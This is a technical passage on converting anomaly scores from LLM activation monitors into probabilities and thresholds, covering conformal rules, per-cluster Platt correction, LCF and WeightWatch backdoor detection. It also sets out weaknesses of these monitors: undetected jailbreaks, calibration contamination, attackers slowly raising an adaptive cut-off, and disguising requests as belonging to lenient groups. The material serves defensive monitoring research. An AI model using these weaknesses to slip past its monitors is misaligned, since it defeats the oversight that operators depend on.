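$$p(s) = \max\left\{0,\ \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)\right\} = \max\left\{0,\ 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}\right) - 1\right\}.$$

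A score at the mean gets 0, a score one standard deviation above it gets 0.68, and a score two above gets 0.95. The map never reverses the order of two inputs, but it gives every score below the mean a 0. Kriegel and colleagues accept this loss because they consider the order of normal inputs uninteresting. If a detector's low scores also carry information, the map discards that information.

The output does not depend on how common bad inputs are, even though it looks like a probability. Suppose every input is normal and the scores are exactly Gaussian. Then $\Phi$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half the inputs get 0 and the other half average 0.5. The mean "probability of being an outlier" is therefore 0.25, although the traffic contains no outliers.

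Outliers also distort $\mu$ and $\sigma$. For the scores 1 to 9 plus two outliers at 20 and 100, the mean is 15 and the standard deviation is 27.3, so the outlier at 20 gets a probability of only 0.15. *Robust Statistical Scaling of Outlier Scores* replaces the usual estimates with robust ones, which a few extreme values cannot move far. With the median (6) and a spread based on the median absolute deviation (4.4), the score of 20 gets 0.998. A monitor that fits its curve to live traffic needs these robust estimates, which matter less when the curve is fitted to clean reference data.

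Kriegel and colleagues also offer a skewed Gamma curve, which suits distances in few dimensions. *A Probabilistic Transformation of Distance-Based Outliers* (Muhr, Affenzeller and Küng, 2023) models the distribution of distances between data points. Its transformation keeps the order of the scores and left detection performance unchanged on the paper's benchmarks. Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis use a Bayesian method to convert scores to probabilities, then use the result to judge how far to trust each of a detector's predictions.

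### Guessing the share of anomalies

A mixture model tries to recover the missing share of bad inputs from the shape of the scores. Gao and Tan, in *Converting Output Scores from Outlier Detection Algorithms into Probability Estimates*, assume that normal scores follow an exponential distribution and outlier scores a Gaussian one. If a share $\alpha$ of the inputs are outliers, Bayes' rule gives

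$$P(\text{outlier} \mid s) = \frac{\alpha\, \mathcal{N}(s;\mu,\sigma^2)}{\alpha\, \mathcal{N}(s;\mu,\sigma^2) + (1-\alpha)\,\lambda e^{-\lambda s}}.$$

The EM algorithm fits all four parameters by alternately estimating each input's label from the current parameters and refitting the parameters to those estimates.

The probability depends heavily on $\alpha$. With $\lambda = 5$, $\mu = 0.7$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, an example that scores 0.7 has a 58% chance of being an outlier if outliers make up 5% of the data, and a 21% chance if they make up 1%. In Gao and Tan's six datasets, between 3% and 9% of the examples were outliers, enough to leave a visible bump in the histogram. If one request in 10,000 is bad, a sample of 10,000 scores contains about one bad request, and the Gaussian part of the mixture will probably fit a bump in the scores of normal requests instead.

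The mixture can also reverse the ranking of high scores. The Gaussian density eventually falls faster than the exponential one, so the estimated probability of an anomaly rises only until $s = \mu + \lambda\sigma^2$, which is 0.75 in the example, and then declines. The most extreme inputs are therefore rated almost certainly normal. A score of 1.0 gets 6%, compared with 58% for a score of 0.7.

Gao and Tan support the Gaussian assumption with a theorem that the distance between a uniformly distributed point and a Gaussian one is Gaussian. The theorem can't be right, because a distance is never negative, and when the uniform range is wide, the distance is close to uniform. Their histograms are better evidence, but they come from a single nearest-neighbour detector.

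Gao and Tan's other method fits an S-shaped curve and treats the labels as unknown. It assigns each input to the class the current curve makes more probable, then refits the curve to those assignments. Every input above a certain score goes to one class and every input below it to the other, so a steeper curve always fits the assignments better. This may be why Kriegel and colleagues found the fits unstable, with too many values near 0 and 1.

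Kriegel and colleagues compared the methods by the average probability assigned to the wrong class, with the outlier and normal classes weighted equally. A constant guess of 0.5 gives an error of 50% on this measure. On handwritten digits recorded as pen movements, with distance to the nearest neighbours as the score, stretching the scores linearly to the range 0 to 1 gave an error of 30.9%. Gaussian scaling gave 12.0%, the S-shaped curve 18.7% and the mixture 24.3%. For scores from a single fitted Gaussian, which is closer to the Mahalanobis detectors used on hidden states, the error was 41.8% with Gaussian scaling and 50.0% with the mixture. This measure depends more on contrast between the groups than on calibration. They chose it because, when outliers are rare, a method that always gives a probability near zero is almost perfectly calibrated but detects no outliers.

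### Fitting the conversion to labels

With labelled examples, the usual choice is Platt scaling, which is logistic regression on the score:

$$P(\text{bad} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(As+B)}}.$$

The exponent $As + B$ is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that the input is bad and the chance that it is normal. The log-odds are exactly linear in $s$ when the scores of both groups are Gaussian with the same variance. If the variances differ, the log-odds also contain a term in $s^2$. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 1 for normal inputs and 2 for bad ones, both centred on 0, the best slope is $A = 0$, so Platt scaling gives every input the same probability. Adding $s^2$ as a second input to the regression would recover the true curve, in which both very low and very high scores have high risk.

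Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises, without requiring an S-shaped curve. It starts from the observed share of bad cases at each score. Wherever a score has a lower share than the next lower score, it merges the two and averages their shares, repeating this until the share never falls as the score rises. The table shows the result for three invented patterns, each with four score bands of equal size.

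| Pattern | Bad cases, lowest to highest band | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly rising | 2%, 10%, 6%, 30% | 2%, 8%, 8%, 30% |
| High at both ends | 30%, 5%, 5%, 30% | 13%, 13%, 13%, 30% |
| Reversed | 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | 15%, 15%, 15%, 15% |

In the first pattern, the small dip may well be noise, so smoothing it is sensible. In the second, the method underestimates the risk at low scores and overestimates it in the middle. In the third, it erases a useful signal that a developer could have kept by reversing the score first. Platt scaling handles the third pattern without reversal, because $A$ can be negative, but it flattens the second. Both methods assume that the score is monotonic, so a developer should plot the share of bad cases by score band before using either.

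Both also learn the share of bad cases in the calibration set. If live traffic has a different share but is otherwise the same, the odds need rescaling:

$$\text{odds}_{\text{live}} = \text{odds}_{\text{cal}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{live}}/(1-\pi_{\text{live}})}{\pi_{\text{cal}}/(1-\pi_{\text{cal}})}.$$

If a curve fitted to equal numbers of good and bad cases gives an input a 0.9 probability of being bad, the odds are 9 to 1. If only one live input in 1,000 is bad, the odds for that input drop to $9/999 \approx 0.009$, a probability of about 0.9%.

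### Directions that have no sign

The sign of some unsupervised scores is arbitrary. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the direction $v$ along which the hidden states vary most, which is an eigenvector of their covariance matrix $\Sigma$. If $\Sigma v = \lambda v$, then $\Sigma(-v) = \lambda(-v)$, so $-v$ is an equally valid solution, and which of the two a program returns depends on its numerical routine. The same projection may therefore separate true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.85 in one run and 0.15 in the next.

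A few labels settle the matter, as long as the direction carries a strong signal. Suppose a developer labels $n$ good and $n$ bad cases and points the direction towards the group with the higher mean. If the projections of both groups are Gaussian with equal variance and the correctly oriented AUROC is $A$, the chance of choosing the wrong sign is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{n}\;\Phi^{-1}(A)\right).$$

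With an AUROC of 0.85, five labelled cases of each kind reduce the chance of getting the sign wrong to 1%. With an AUROC of 0.60, five of each leave a 29% chance, and reducing it to 5% takes 43 of each. The labelled cases also have to resemble the monitored traffic. Lee and colleagues fitted a direction to prepared answers, and it pointed slightly the wrong way for the model's own answers.

### A detector with a different scale in every cluster

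If a detector ranks some inputs correctly and others in reverse, choosing one sign for all its scores won't fix the order. Chen and colleagues encountered this problem and used labels to correct the order separately in each region of the activation space.

Their simpler detector, FreqMask-KM, takes the hidden state at the last token of the model's response and passes it through a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. It divides the safe training examples into 50 to 200 clusters of similar feature vectors, and keeps only the 25 to 400 features that are active most often on safe data. A new response goes to the cluster with the nearest centre. If $z$ is its feature vector, $\mu_c$ the centre of that cluster and $M$ the set of features kept, the score is

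$$s(x) = \sum_{j \in M} |z_j - \mu_{c,j}|.$$

A second version, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns a separate set of features for each cluster and uses the reconstruction error as its score. On most models, it also makes a small adjustment to the autoencoder.

Chen and colleagues tested both on six models, with three kinds of unsafe material: requests for harmful content, hateful language and jailbreak attacks. Averaged over the three, FreqMask-KM's AUROC ranged from 0.762 to 0.937 across the models, and it caught 26% to 68% of the unsafe cases at a 5% false-positive rate. A single Mahalanobis distance did slightly worse on five of the six models and better on Gemma 4 26B.

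These detectors are fitted without unsafe examples, but Chen and colleagues chose their settings by AUROC, which requires labeled unsafe examples. The results depended heavily on those settings. On Ministral 8B, FreqMask-KM had an AUROC of 0.914 with 50 clusters and about 0.77 with either 25 or 100. On Qwen3 8B with 100 clusters, keeping 200 features gave an AUROC of 0.915, while keeping 50 gave 0.378, which means unsafe examples tended to score as less anomalous than safe ones. A developer without labels could not have detected this reversal.

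A single threshold can flag very different shares of safe responses in different topic clusters. On Llama 3 8B, Chen and colleagues set one threshold that flagged 5% of safe responses overall, then looked at the 98 clusters with at least ten safe examples. The threshold flagged none of the safe responses in 71 of these clusters and more than half of the safe responses in seven others. Typical scores differed by roughly a factor of ten between clusters on every model.

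The subtraction and division that correct for topic could also put the clusters on a common scale, using only normal data. But this would not help with harmless material of a kind new to the detector, or in clusters where unsafe responses lie closer to the centre than safe ones. Chen and colleagues found such clusters on every model they tested.

### The per-cluster correction

The correction gives each cluster its own Platt curve,

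$$g(x) = a_{c(x)}\, s(x) + b_{c(x)}, \qquad P(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g(x)}},$$

and then applies one threshold to $g$. The offset $b_c$ raises or lowers a whole cluster relative to the others. The slope $a_c$ sets how much the distance counts, and a negative slope reverses the ranking inside the cluster. A single pair $(a, b)$ with a positive slope for all clusters would leave the AUROC exactly where it was.

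Chen and colleagues fit the curves to a fraction $p$ of the unsafe responses, the same fraction of a set of harmless but unfamiliar responses, and half of the ordinary safe ones, reasoning that ordinary data are plentiful. They count the harmless unfamiliar responses as safe. Because they sample the groups at different rates, they weight each labelled point by the number of points it represents: $1/p$ for unsafe and unfamiliar responses, and 2 for ordinary safe ones.

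Some clusters contain only a few labelled points, or none. The method therefore first fits one pair $(a_0, b_0)$ to all labelled points together, and then pulls each cluster towards it:

$$(a_c, b_c) = \arg\min_{a,b} \sum_{i \in c} w_i\, \ell(y_i,\, a s_i + b) + \lambda\left[(a-a_0)^2 + (b-b_0)^2\right].$$

Here $\ell$ is the logistic loss, $y_i$ is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and cross-validation on the labelled data selects $\lambda$ from 1, 10 and 100. A cluster without labels keeps the global pair. Pulling towards zero instead would remove the score's effect in these clusters, even though there is no evidence against it there.

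In an invented example, a cluster has only two possible scores, 1 and 3. With $p = 1\%$, each labelled unsafe response has a weight of 100.

| Score | Unsafe labels (weighted) | Safe labels (weighted) | Odds of unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (200) | 50 (100) | 2 |
| 3 | 1 (100) | 400 (800) | 1/8 |

Without the pull towards the global pair, the curve passes through both points exactly:

$$a + b = \log 2, \qquad 3a + b = -\log 8.$$

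Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $2a = -\log 16$, so $a = -\log 4 = -1.39$ and $b = \log 8 = 2.08$. The slope is negative because low scores indicate danger here.

Leaving out the weights would make the odds 50 times lower at both scores, which would keep the slope and reduce the offset by $\log 50 = 3.9$. If this happened in every cluster, the ranking would not change. But in a cluster full of unfamiliar harmless responses, both sides of the odds have a weight of 100, so the offset would stay about the same and the cluster would move up relative to the rest.

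Now suppose the global pair is $a_0 = 1$, $b_0 = -2$, so that elsewhere a higher score means more danger.

| Fit | Slope | Offset | P(unsafe) at score 1 | P(unsafe) at score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global pair | 1 | −2 | 27% | 73% |
| Cluster alone | −1.39 | 2.08 | 67% | 11% |
| Combined, $\lambda = 10$ | −0.63 | 0.20 | 39% | 15% |
| Combined, $\lambda = 100$ | 0.18 | −1.77 | 17% | 23% |

A moderate penalty keeps the reversal, while a strong one cancels it. The evidence for the reversal in this cluster is three unsafe labels, but the weights count them as 300, so they influence the fit more than three observations justify. The result also depends on the units of the score, because the penalty applies equally to the slope and offset. The thresholds at a 5% false-positive rate ranged from 18.9 on Gemma to 2,094 on GPT-OSS 20B, so anyone adapting the method should standardise the scores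 before choosing $\lambda$.

### Results on unfamiliar harmless inputs

To measure the effect on benign novelty, Chen and colleagues added two harmless datasets absent from the reference data. One has 10,042 exercises in completing descriptions of everyday scenes, and the other has 43,835 ordinary requests for help. The table shows FreqMask-KM's results before and after correction with 1% of the labels. Recall (the true-positive rate) and false alarms both use a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary safe responses.

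| Model | AUROC | Unsafe responses caught | False alarms on benign novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.265 → 0.986 | 0% → 97% | 92% → 0.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.522 → 0.973 | 5% → 84% | 73% → 1.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.712 → 0.978 | 14% → 91% | 16% → 1.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.386 → 0.985 | 0% → 98% | 83% → 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.750 → 0.969 | 30% → 78% | 12% → 4.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.454 → 0.962 | 0.4% → 68% | 62% → 2.6% |

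Before the correction, the monitor on Qwen2 flagged 92% of the unfamiliar harmless responses and almost none of the unsafe ones, which clearly shows that distance measures unfamiliarity. After the correction, the two versions of the detector had AUROCs between 0.962 and 0.990, and neither flagged more than 4.1% of the unfamiliar harmless responses.

The correction works because unsafe responses and benign but novel ones fall mostly into different clusters. Depending on the model, between two and nine clusters contained half of all unsafe responses, and between one and three contained half of the benign novelty. These two groups of clusters did not overlap on any model, so moving the first group up the ranking and the second down corrects most of the order.

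The same correction also helped other detectors. With it, a Gaussian mixture had AUROCs from 0.901 to 0.985. But CVDD, a neural one-class detector, remained at 0.317 on Gemma, where Chen and colleagues say its raw score was almost uninformative.

### Why the starting point looks so poor

The uncorrected figures are far lower than those in Chen and colleagues' main comparison, where the same detector caught 43% of unsafe responses on Qwen3 rather than none. The test protocol explains part of the difference.

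The AUROC is lower in this test than in the main comparison because this test adds more than 50,000 unfamiliar safe responses to the ordinary ones, and many of them score higher than the unsafe responses. The added responses don't affect recall, because both tests set the threshold using only ordinary safe responses.

The two tests do average recall differently. The main comparison calculates recall separately for the three kinds of harm and takes the mean, while this test pools all unsafe responses, so the largest category dominates. That could produce a large gap, but probably not one from 43% to zero. With about 314,000 unsafe responses, a pooled recall that rounds to 0.000 means fewer than 160 were flagged. For the three categories to still average 43%, one would need fewer than about 370 responses and another fewer than about 1,100. Categories that small are unlikely in a pool of this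 size, so some other difference between the two tests probably contributes. Until someone identifies it, the rise from 0% to 98% on Qwen3 is an unreliable measure of what the correction adds.

### How much the labels explain

The 1% budget amounts to about 3,100 unsafe responses and 540 unfamiliar harmless ones, and many operators have never collected that many confirmed failures. But with only about ten unsafe examples, FreqMask-KM's AUROC was between 0.730 and 0.892, higher than without correction on every model. The uncorrected scores were easy to beat because the detector does so badly on this test. Chen and colleagues note that a correction fitted to so few labels can make results worse on ordinary safe traffic, where the uncorrected detector already works well.

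A more serious limitation is that the labels come from the same three harmful and two harmless datasets as the test. The reason for using an unsupervised detector was that new kinds of attack keep appearing. The correction makes the detector depend on labelled harms again, and the test includes no kind of harm that is missing from the labels. The corrected FreqMask-KM did better than a supervised linear probe on four models and worse on two, in a comparison where the probe had AUROCs from 0.953 to 0.981. That is a good result for a classifier that needs few labels, but it provides little evidence about how well the detector would handle unfamiliar attacks.

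The anomaly score may contribute less than cluster membership does. On Llama 3, a single cluster contained 60,372 unsafe responses and 510 safe ones, so calling every response in it unsafe would nearly always be right, regardless of the response's distance from the centre. A correction that learned only the offsets $b_c$ would just record which clusters are suspicious and which are harmless. Setting every slope to zero and repeating the test would show how much the distance adds.

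Such a table can cause both false alarms and missed harms. A harmless response that resembles the hateful-language dataset in style would land in a cluster whose score the correction has raised. A harmful answer phrased like ordinary help could land in a cluster whose score the correction has lowered, making the monitor less likely to flag it than before. The fair test is to leave one kind of harm out of the labels, fit the correction to the other two, and measure recall on the one left out. The two harmless datasets should be held out in the same way.

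In a separate test, Chen and colleagues tried the detector on a jailbreak method from outside its evaluation data, apparently using the uncorrected score at its normal threshold. The method adapts its wording until the model stops refusing, but does not try to lower the anomaly score. It succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests to Llama 3 and 47 of 50 to Qwen2, and the detector flagged none of them.

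The corrected outputs are also not probabilities for live traffic. The weights restore the proportions of the test data, at least 55% of which is unsafe. Suppose one live response in 1,000 is unsafe and nothing else changes. By the odds formula, a response that the corrected detector rates 90% likely to be unsafe would then be at most 0.7% likely to be unsafe. This adjustment is uniform, so it doesn't change the order of the responses, and the operator can still use the ranking.

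## Setting a threshold from normal data alone

An operator with no confirmed failures cannot estimate how many a monitor will catch, but can still control how many normal inputs it flags. For a false-positive rate of $\alpha$, the ideal cut-off is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of all normal scores, which is the value that a share $\alpha$ of them exceed. The operator cannot observe all normal scores, so they must estimate this value from a calibration set of normal examples.

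### From the quantile rule to a conformal threshold

A threshold that leaves a share $\alpha$ of the calibration scores above it flags more than $\alpha$ of new normal inputs on average. With 200 scores and a 10% target, the threshold is the 180th smallest score. The 200 scores divide the number line into 201 gaps, and a new normal score is equally likely to fall into any of them. Since 21 gaps lie above the 180th score, the monitor flags an average of $21/201 = 10.4\%$ of normal inputs. The error grows as the calibration set shrinks. With 20 scores, the same rule flags $3/21 = 14.3\%$.

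The conformal version of the rule counts the new input as one more member of the set. If $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$ are the sorted scores, the cut-off is

$$\tau = s_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

For $n = 200$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, $201 \times 0.9 = 180.9$, which rounds up to 181, so the operator uses the 181st smallest score as the threshold. Twenty of the 201 gaps lie above it, so the average false-positive rate is $20/201 \approx 9.95\%$.

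The same rule can be written with a p-value, which ranks the new score among the calibration scores. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, treat low scores as suspicious. With the direction reversed to suit a distance, their formula is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

The monitor flags $x$ when $p(x) \le \alpha$. If 12 of 200 calibration scores equal or exceed the new input's score, the p-value is $13/201 = 0.065$, so the monitor flags the input at $\alpha = 0.10$ but not at $\alpha = 0.05$. The p-value does not mean that the input has a 6.5% chance of being normal.

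For a normal input, the guarantee is

$$P\big(p(x) \le t\big) \le t \quad \text{for every } t \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

The guarantee holds for any distribution of scores and any detector, including a useless one. It requires the calibration scores and the new normal score to be exchangeable, so that the new score is equally likely to take any rank in the combined list. Prompts collected in June may not be exchangeable with traffic in December. Two hundred prompts from ten users also contain less information than 200 from different users. The score must treat calibration and live inputs alike, which is why *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, requires the score's training to be independent of the calibration data. A developer who tries several layers and keeps the one with the lowest calibration scores breaks this condition, even if nothing was trained on the calibration data.

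### Any one calibration set can be unlucky

The figure of 9.95% is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. An operator has only one. If the scores are independent and continuous, Bates and colleagues show that the true false-positive rate for a given set follows a Beta distribution:

$$\text{FPR} \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor.$$

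For 200 examples and a 10% target this is Beta(20, 181), with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{20 \times 181}{201^2 \times 202}} = 0.021.$$

An operator who aims for a 10% false-positive rate can expect to get roughly 8–12%, and fewer than 2% of calibration sets will give a rate above 15%.

An operator who needs more assurance can set the threshold at a higher-ranked score. If the threshold is the 186th smallest score instead of the 181st, about 91% of calibration sets give a true rate of 10% or less. The average rate falls to 7.5%, but the monitor will also miss more bad cases. This adjustment works for one target chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues also construct p-values that remain valid at all cut-offs at once for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration examples, their adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible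 p-value, 0.001, to about 0.005.

### Why LCF flags more than its target

LCF, a monitor that combines distances from every layer, sets its threshold at the 90th percentile of 200 clean scores. The table shows the share of normal inputs that LCF actually flagged in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*. The backdoor averages exclude two models, as the paper does.

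| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors, average | 12.5% | 15.2% | 14.8% | 15.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.0% | 16.5% | 17.0% | 22.0% |
| Prompt injection, emails | 15% | 14% | 14% | 15% |
| Prompt injection, coding questions | 17% | 13% | 14% | 19% |

The LCF paper attributes the excess to finite-sample variance. Variance should produce rates on both sides of the target, but all 16 figures lie above it. Rates were above 10% in 53 of the 56 individual backdoor tests, exactly 10% in one and below 10% in two.

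Many of these 56 tests may share the same clean prompts, so they can't be treated as independent. With 200 calibration and 200 test inputs, chance alone gives the measured rate a standard deviation of about 3 points, so one unlucky pair of sets could raise the rates in a whole row of the table. The injection results are harder to explain by chance, because they come from five-fold cross-validation on 100 clean inputs. Each input is tested once and helps set the cut-off in the other four rounds, so chance differences between calibration and test inputs largely cancel out. A fixed score would flag about 10 or 11 of the 100 inputs, but LCF flagged 13 to 19.

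One possible cause is that LCF reuses its calibration examples, though this is an inference from the published procedure and the paper does not test it. LCF sets its cut-off by leaving out one example at a time and scoring it using the rest. But the paper describes refitting only the Ledoit–Wolf covariance between layers, not the means and standard deviations calculated earlier. The left-out example therefore still affects the centre and spread used to score it, while a live input does not.

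The effect can be calculated for independent Gaussian coordinates. By the definition of the sample standard deviation, the squared standardised values of the $n$ reference examples average exactly $(n-1)/n$ in each coordinate. For a fresh example, the estimated mean is slightly off and the estimated variance sometimes too small, so the average is higher:

$$\text{reference: } \frac{n-1}{n} = 0.995, \qquad \text{fresh: } \left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{n-1}{n-3} = 1.015.$$

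Multiplying by the number of coordinates, 4,096, and taking square roots gives typical distances of 63.8 for reference examples and 64.5 for fresh ones. The distances have a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so an ordinary fresh input lies about 0.9 standard deviations above the reference average. If the alarm depended on a single layer, a cut-off meant to flag 10% of normal inputs would flag about 35% of fresh ones.

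The effect on real hidden states is probably smaller, so the calculation explains the direction of the overshoot better than its size. Correlated coordinates widen the spread of distances without changing the gap. With pairwise correlations of 0.1, the single-layer rate would be only about 12%. Combining layers reduces the effect further when their scores rise and fall together. A shift of 0.9 standard deviations at each of 32 layers, with correlations of 0.9 between layers, would raise a 10% false-positive rate to about 12%.

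Coordinates that rarely change could add to the problem. In any coordinate, a reference example can lie at most $(n-1)/\sqrt{n} = 14.1$ sample standard deviations from the mean, because an extreme value inflates the standard deviation it is measured against. This limit doesn't apply to fresh examples, which aren't used to compute the standard deviation.

Reuse is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the LCF paper, the single-layer version had average false-positive rates of 10.7% to 13.9% across the four models. On three models, it flagged 14–19% of normal inputs when the planted behaviour was an insult but only 7–9% when it was a refusal, whereas reuse should raise both rates. Chance could produce this split if the backdoored models for each behaviour share their clean prompts, so the paper's explanation may account for part of the pattern.

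Setting the cut-off on 200 new normal examples would test the two explanations. If the average rate fell to about 10%, reuse would be the likely cause. A developer who cannot collect more data can split the existing examples, fitting every statistic on one half and setting the cut-off on the other. This restores the conformal guarantee but leaves fewer examples for estimating the covariance matrix. Alternatively, the developer can leave out one example at a time and refit all the statistics on the rest. This uses the data more fully and removes most of the asymmetry, but does not give the same exact guarantee. If the hidden states are saved, it needs no further runs of the language model.

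### How many examples a low target needs

Most operators of a busy system will want a false-positive rate well below 10%. With $n$ normal examples, the smallest possible conformal p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so the rule cannot flag anything at a target rate of $\alpha$ unless it has at least $1/\alpha - 1$ examples.

| Target rate | Minimum number of examples | Number for a spread of about 20% of the target |
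|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 249 |
| 1% | 99 | 2,499 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 24,999 |

The minimum number of calibration examples is too small in practice. With 99 examples and a 1% target, the cut-off is the highest calibration score. The true false-positive rate then averages 1% across calibration sets, but its standard deviation is also about 1%, and there is a 14% chance that it exceeds 2%. The spread relative to the target is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, so it depends on the expected number of calibration scores above the cut-off. Even with 1,600 examples, a 1% target has about a 3% chance of giving a true rate above 1.5%.

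A cut-off based on so few extreme scores is also sensitive to contamination. If one of the 99 supposedly normal examples is a jailbreak with a very high score, that score becomes the cut-off, and the monitor will not flag anything that scores lower. Checking the highest-scoring calibration examples by hand takes little time and catches this error. The operator should remove only the examples that turn out not to be normal, because deleting harmless ones that look odd would bias the cut-off downwards.

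### Extrapolating the tail

Extreme-value theory offers a way to set a cut-off beyond the highest score observed. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high level $u$ approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

$$P(S - u > y \mid S > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\beta$ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape $\xi$ determines how quickly the tail thins out. A positive $\xi$ gives a heavy tail, $\xi = 0$ an exponential one, and a negative $\xi$ a tail that ends at a finite value. If $N_u$ of the $n$ calibration scores exceed $u$, multiplying this probability by $N_u/n$ and setting the result equal to the target $q$ gives the cut-off

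$$z_q = u + \frac{\beta}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{qn}{N_u}\right)^{-\xi} - 1\right].$$

*Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) uses this formula to monitor data streams. Its algorithm updates the tail estimate as new high values arrive, but leaves out values it flags as anomalies.

Suppose that 20 of 200 normal scores exceed $u = 8$, the estimated scale is $\beta = 1$, and the target is 0.1%. The conformal rule would need at least 999 examples, whereas the formula gives an answer with 200:

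| Estimated shape $\xi$ | Cut-off for a 0.1% target |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 11.0 |
| 0 | 12.6 |
| 0.2 | 15.6 |

The cut-off depends on the shape parameter, which 20 excesses are too few to estimate precisely. When the true shape is near zero, the estimate's standard error is about $1/\sqrt{20} = 0.22$, so all three rows could describe the same data. If the operator sets the cut-off at 12.6 but the true shape is 0.2, the monitor flags 0.38% of normal inputs, nearly four times the target. If the true shape is −0.2, no more than about one normal input in three million exceeds the cut-off, and the monitor misses bad cases that a lower cut-off would have caught with very few extra false alarms.

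The formula also assumes that scores beyond the observed range follow the same tail as those within it. That is doubtful for a language model whose traffic mixes many topics. If one request in 500 is in a rare language and scores far above the rest, a set of 200 examples has about a two-in-three chance of containing none of them. The fitted curve then describes only the tail of the common languages. Updating the estimate from live traffic helps with harmless drift, but it lets an attacker gradually raise the cut-off by sending inputs that score just below it.

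### Flagging low scores as well as high ones

Some failures make a score unusually low, so a monitor may need a cut-off at each end. The operator can divide the allowed false alarms between them. With 200 examples and a 10% target, flagging everything below the 10th smallest score or above the 191st leaves 10 gaps at each end, again giving an average rate of 9.95%. A high score must then be more extreme to be flagged, because only half of the allowed false alarms remain for that end.

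*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses a two-sided rule that flags any value outside the range observed so far. Its monitor, WeightWatch, is designed to detect behaviour added by fine-tuning. It subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned ones and finds the 40 main directions per layer in which the difference changes the model's activations. For each direction, it records the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation in normal conversations. It flags a new conversation if any token's similarity falls outside the range for any direction by more than 0.01.

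The false-positive rate follows from the same ranking argument as the conformal rule. Among $n$ exchangeable conversations, the newest has a $1/n$ chance of containing the lowest value and a $1/n$ chance of containing the highest. Adding these chances over $t$ directions gives

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{2t}{n}.$$

For Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, WeightWatch leaves out the last three and monitors $29 \times 40 = 1{,}160$ directions. With about 45,000 calibration conversations, the bound on the false alarm rate is 5%, or 10% if the separate ranges for user and assistant tokens are both counted. The measured rates on later conversations from the same sources were below 1%. The bound is loose because it adds up the rates for all directions as if each direction would flag a different conversation, but one unusual conversation can fall outside the range in many directions at once.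 The margin reduces false alarms further.

WeightWatch flagged at least 93% of conversations with a backdoor trigger in eight of nine set-ups, and 67% in the ninth. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that two of the ninth model's triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", had stretched the ranges because they were common in the calibration data. When they trained a similar model with rarer triggers, the share flagged from the prompt alone rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the response rose only from 67% to 70%. Contamination of the calibration data therefore seems to explain only part of the lower detection rate, although the retrained model was also somewhat incoherent.

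The rule is inherently vulnerable to contamination because one bad conversation in the calibration data can stretch a range enough to admit similar ones. WeightWatch also widens a range after each alarm, which prevents repeated alarms about similar harmless inputs but may let a second attack of the same kind through. An operator could avoid this by widening the range only after a reviewer has judged the input harmless.

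Trimming the ranges protects against extreme calibration examples, but it produces many more false positives when there are many directions. On a model trained to forget hazardous knowledge, Zhong and Raghunathan dropped the top and bottom 0.1% of the recorded similarities in each direction, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.94% to 8.54%. They trimmed the ranges to intervene in the model's activations more often, but the result also shows how a small false-positive rate in each range adds up over more than a thousand ranges.

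### Separate thresholds for separate groups

WeightWatch keeps separate ranges for user and assistant tokens because the model responds differently to the two. Suppose similarities to one direction normally run from −0.1 to 0.1 for user tokens and from 0.2 to 0.4 for assistant tokens. A pooled range would run from −0.1 to 0.4, so a user token at 0.3 would go unflagged, though it is far outside the normal range for user tokens.

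The same idea applies to topics, languages and types of task. If the monitor ranks each input only against calibration examples from its own group, the conformal guarantee holds within every group. In the earlier invented example of recipes, history and code, separate cut-offs at a 5% false-positive rate would catch all 100 bad answers, while a single cut-off would catch ten.

With a separate threshold for each group, a 0.1% false-positive target requires at least 999 normal examples per group, or about 50,000 for 50 topics. An operator with fewer examples can merge similar groups or accept a higher target for the small ones. The rule that assigns inputs to groups must be fixed before calibration and applied the same way to live traffic. The false-positive guarantee holds even if the rule misclassifies some inputs, but an attacker may be able to disguise a request as belonging to a group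 where high scores are normal.

Equal false-positive rates across topics are also not always the best use of a reviewer's time. If nearly all attacks involve code, it may make sense to allow more false alarms on code and fewer on recipes. That choice depends on where the bad cases are, so normal data alone cannot justify it.

### Controlling the share of alerts that are false

Most alerts can be false even when the false-positive rate is low. If one request in 1,000 is bad, a monitor that catches every bad request and flags 1% of normal ones will raise about ten false alerts for every correct one. An operator who reviews stored logs may prefer to limit the expected share of alerts that are false, which is called the false discovery rate.

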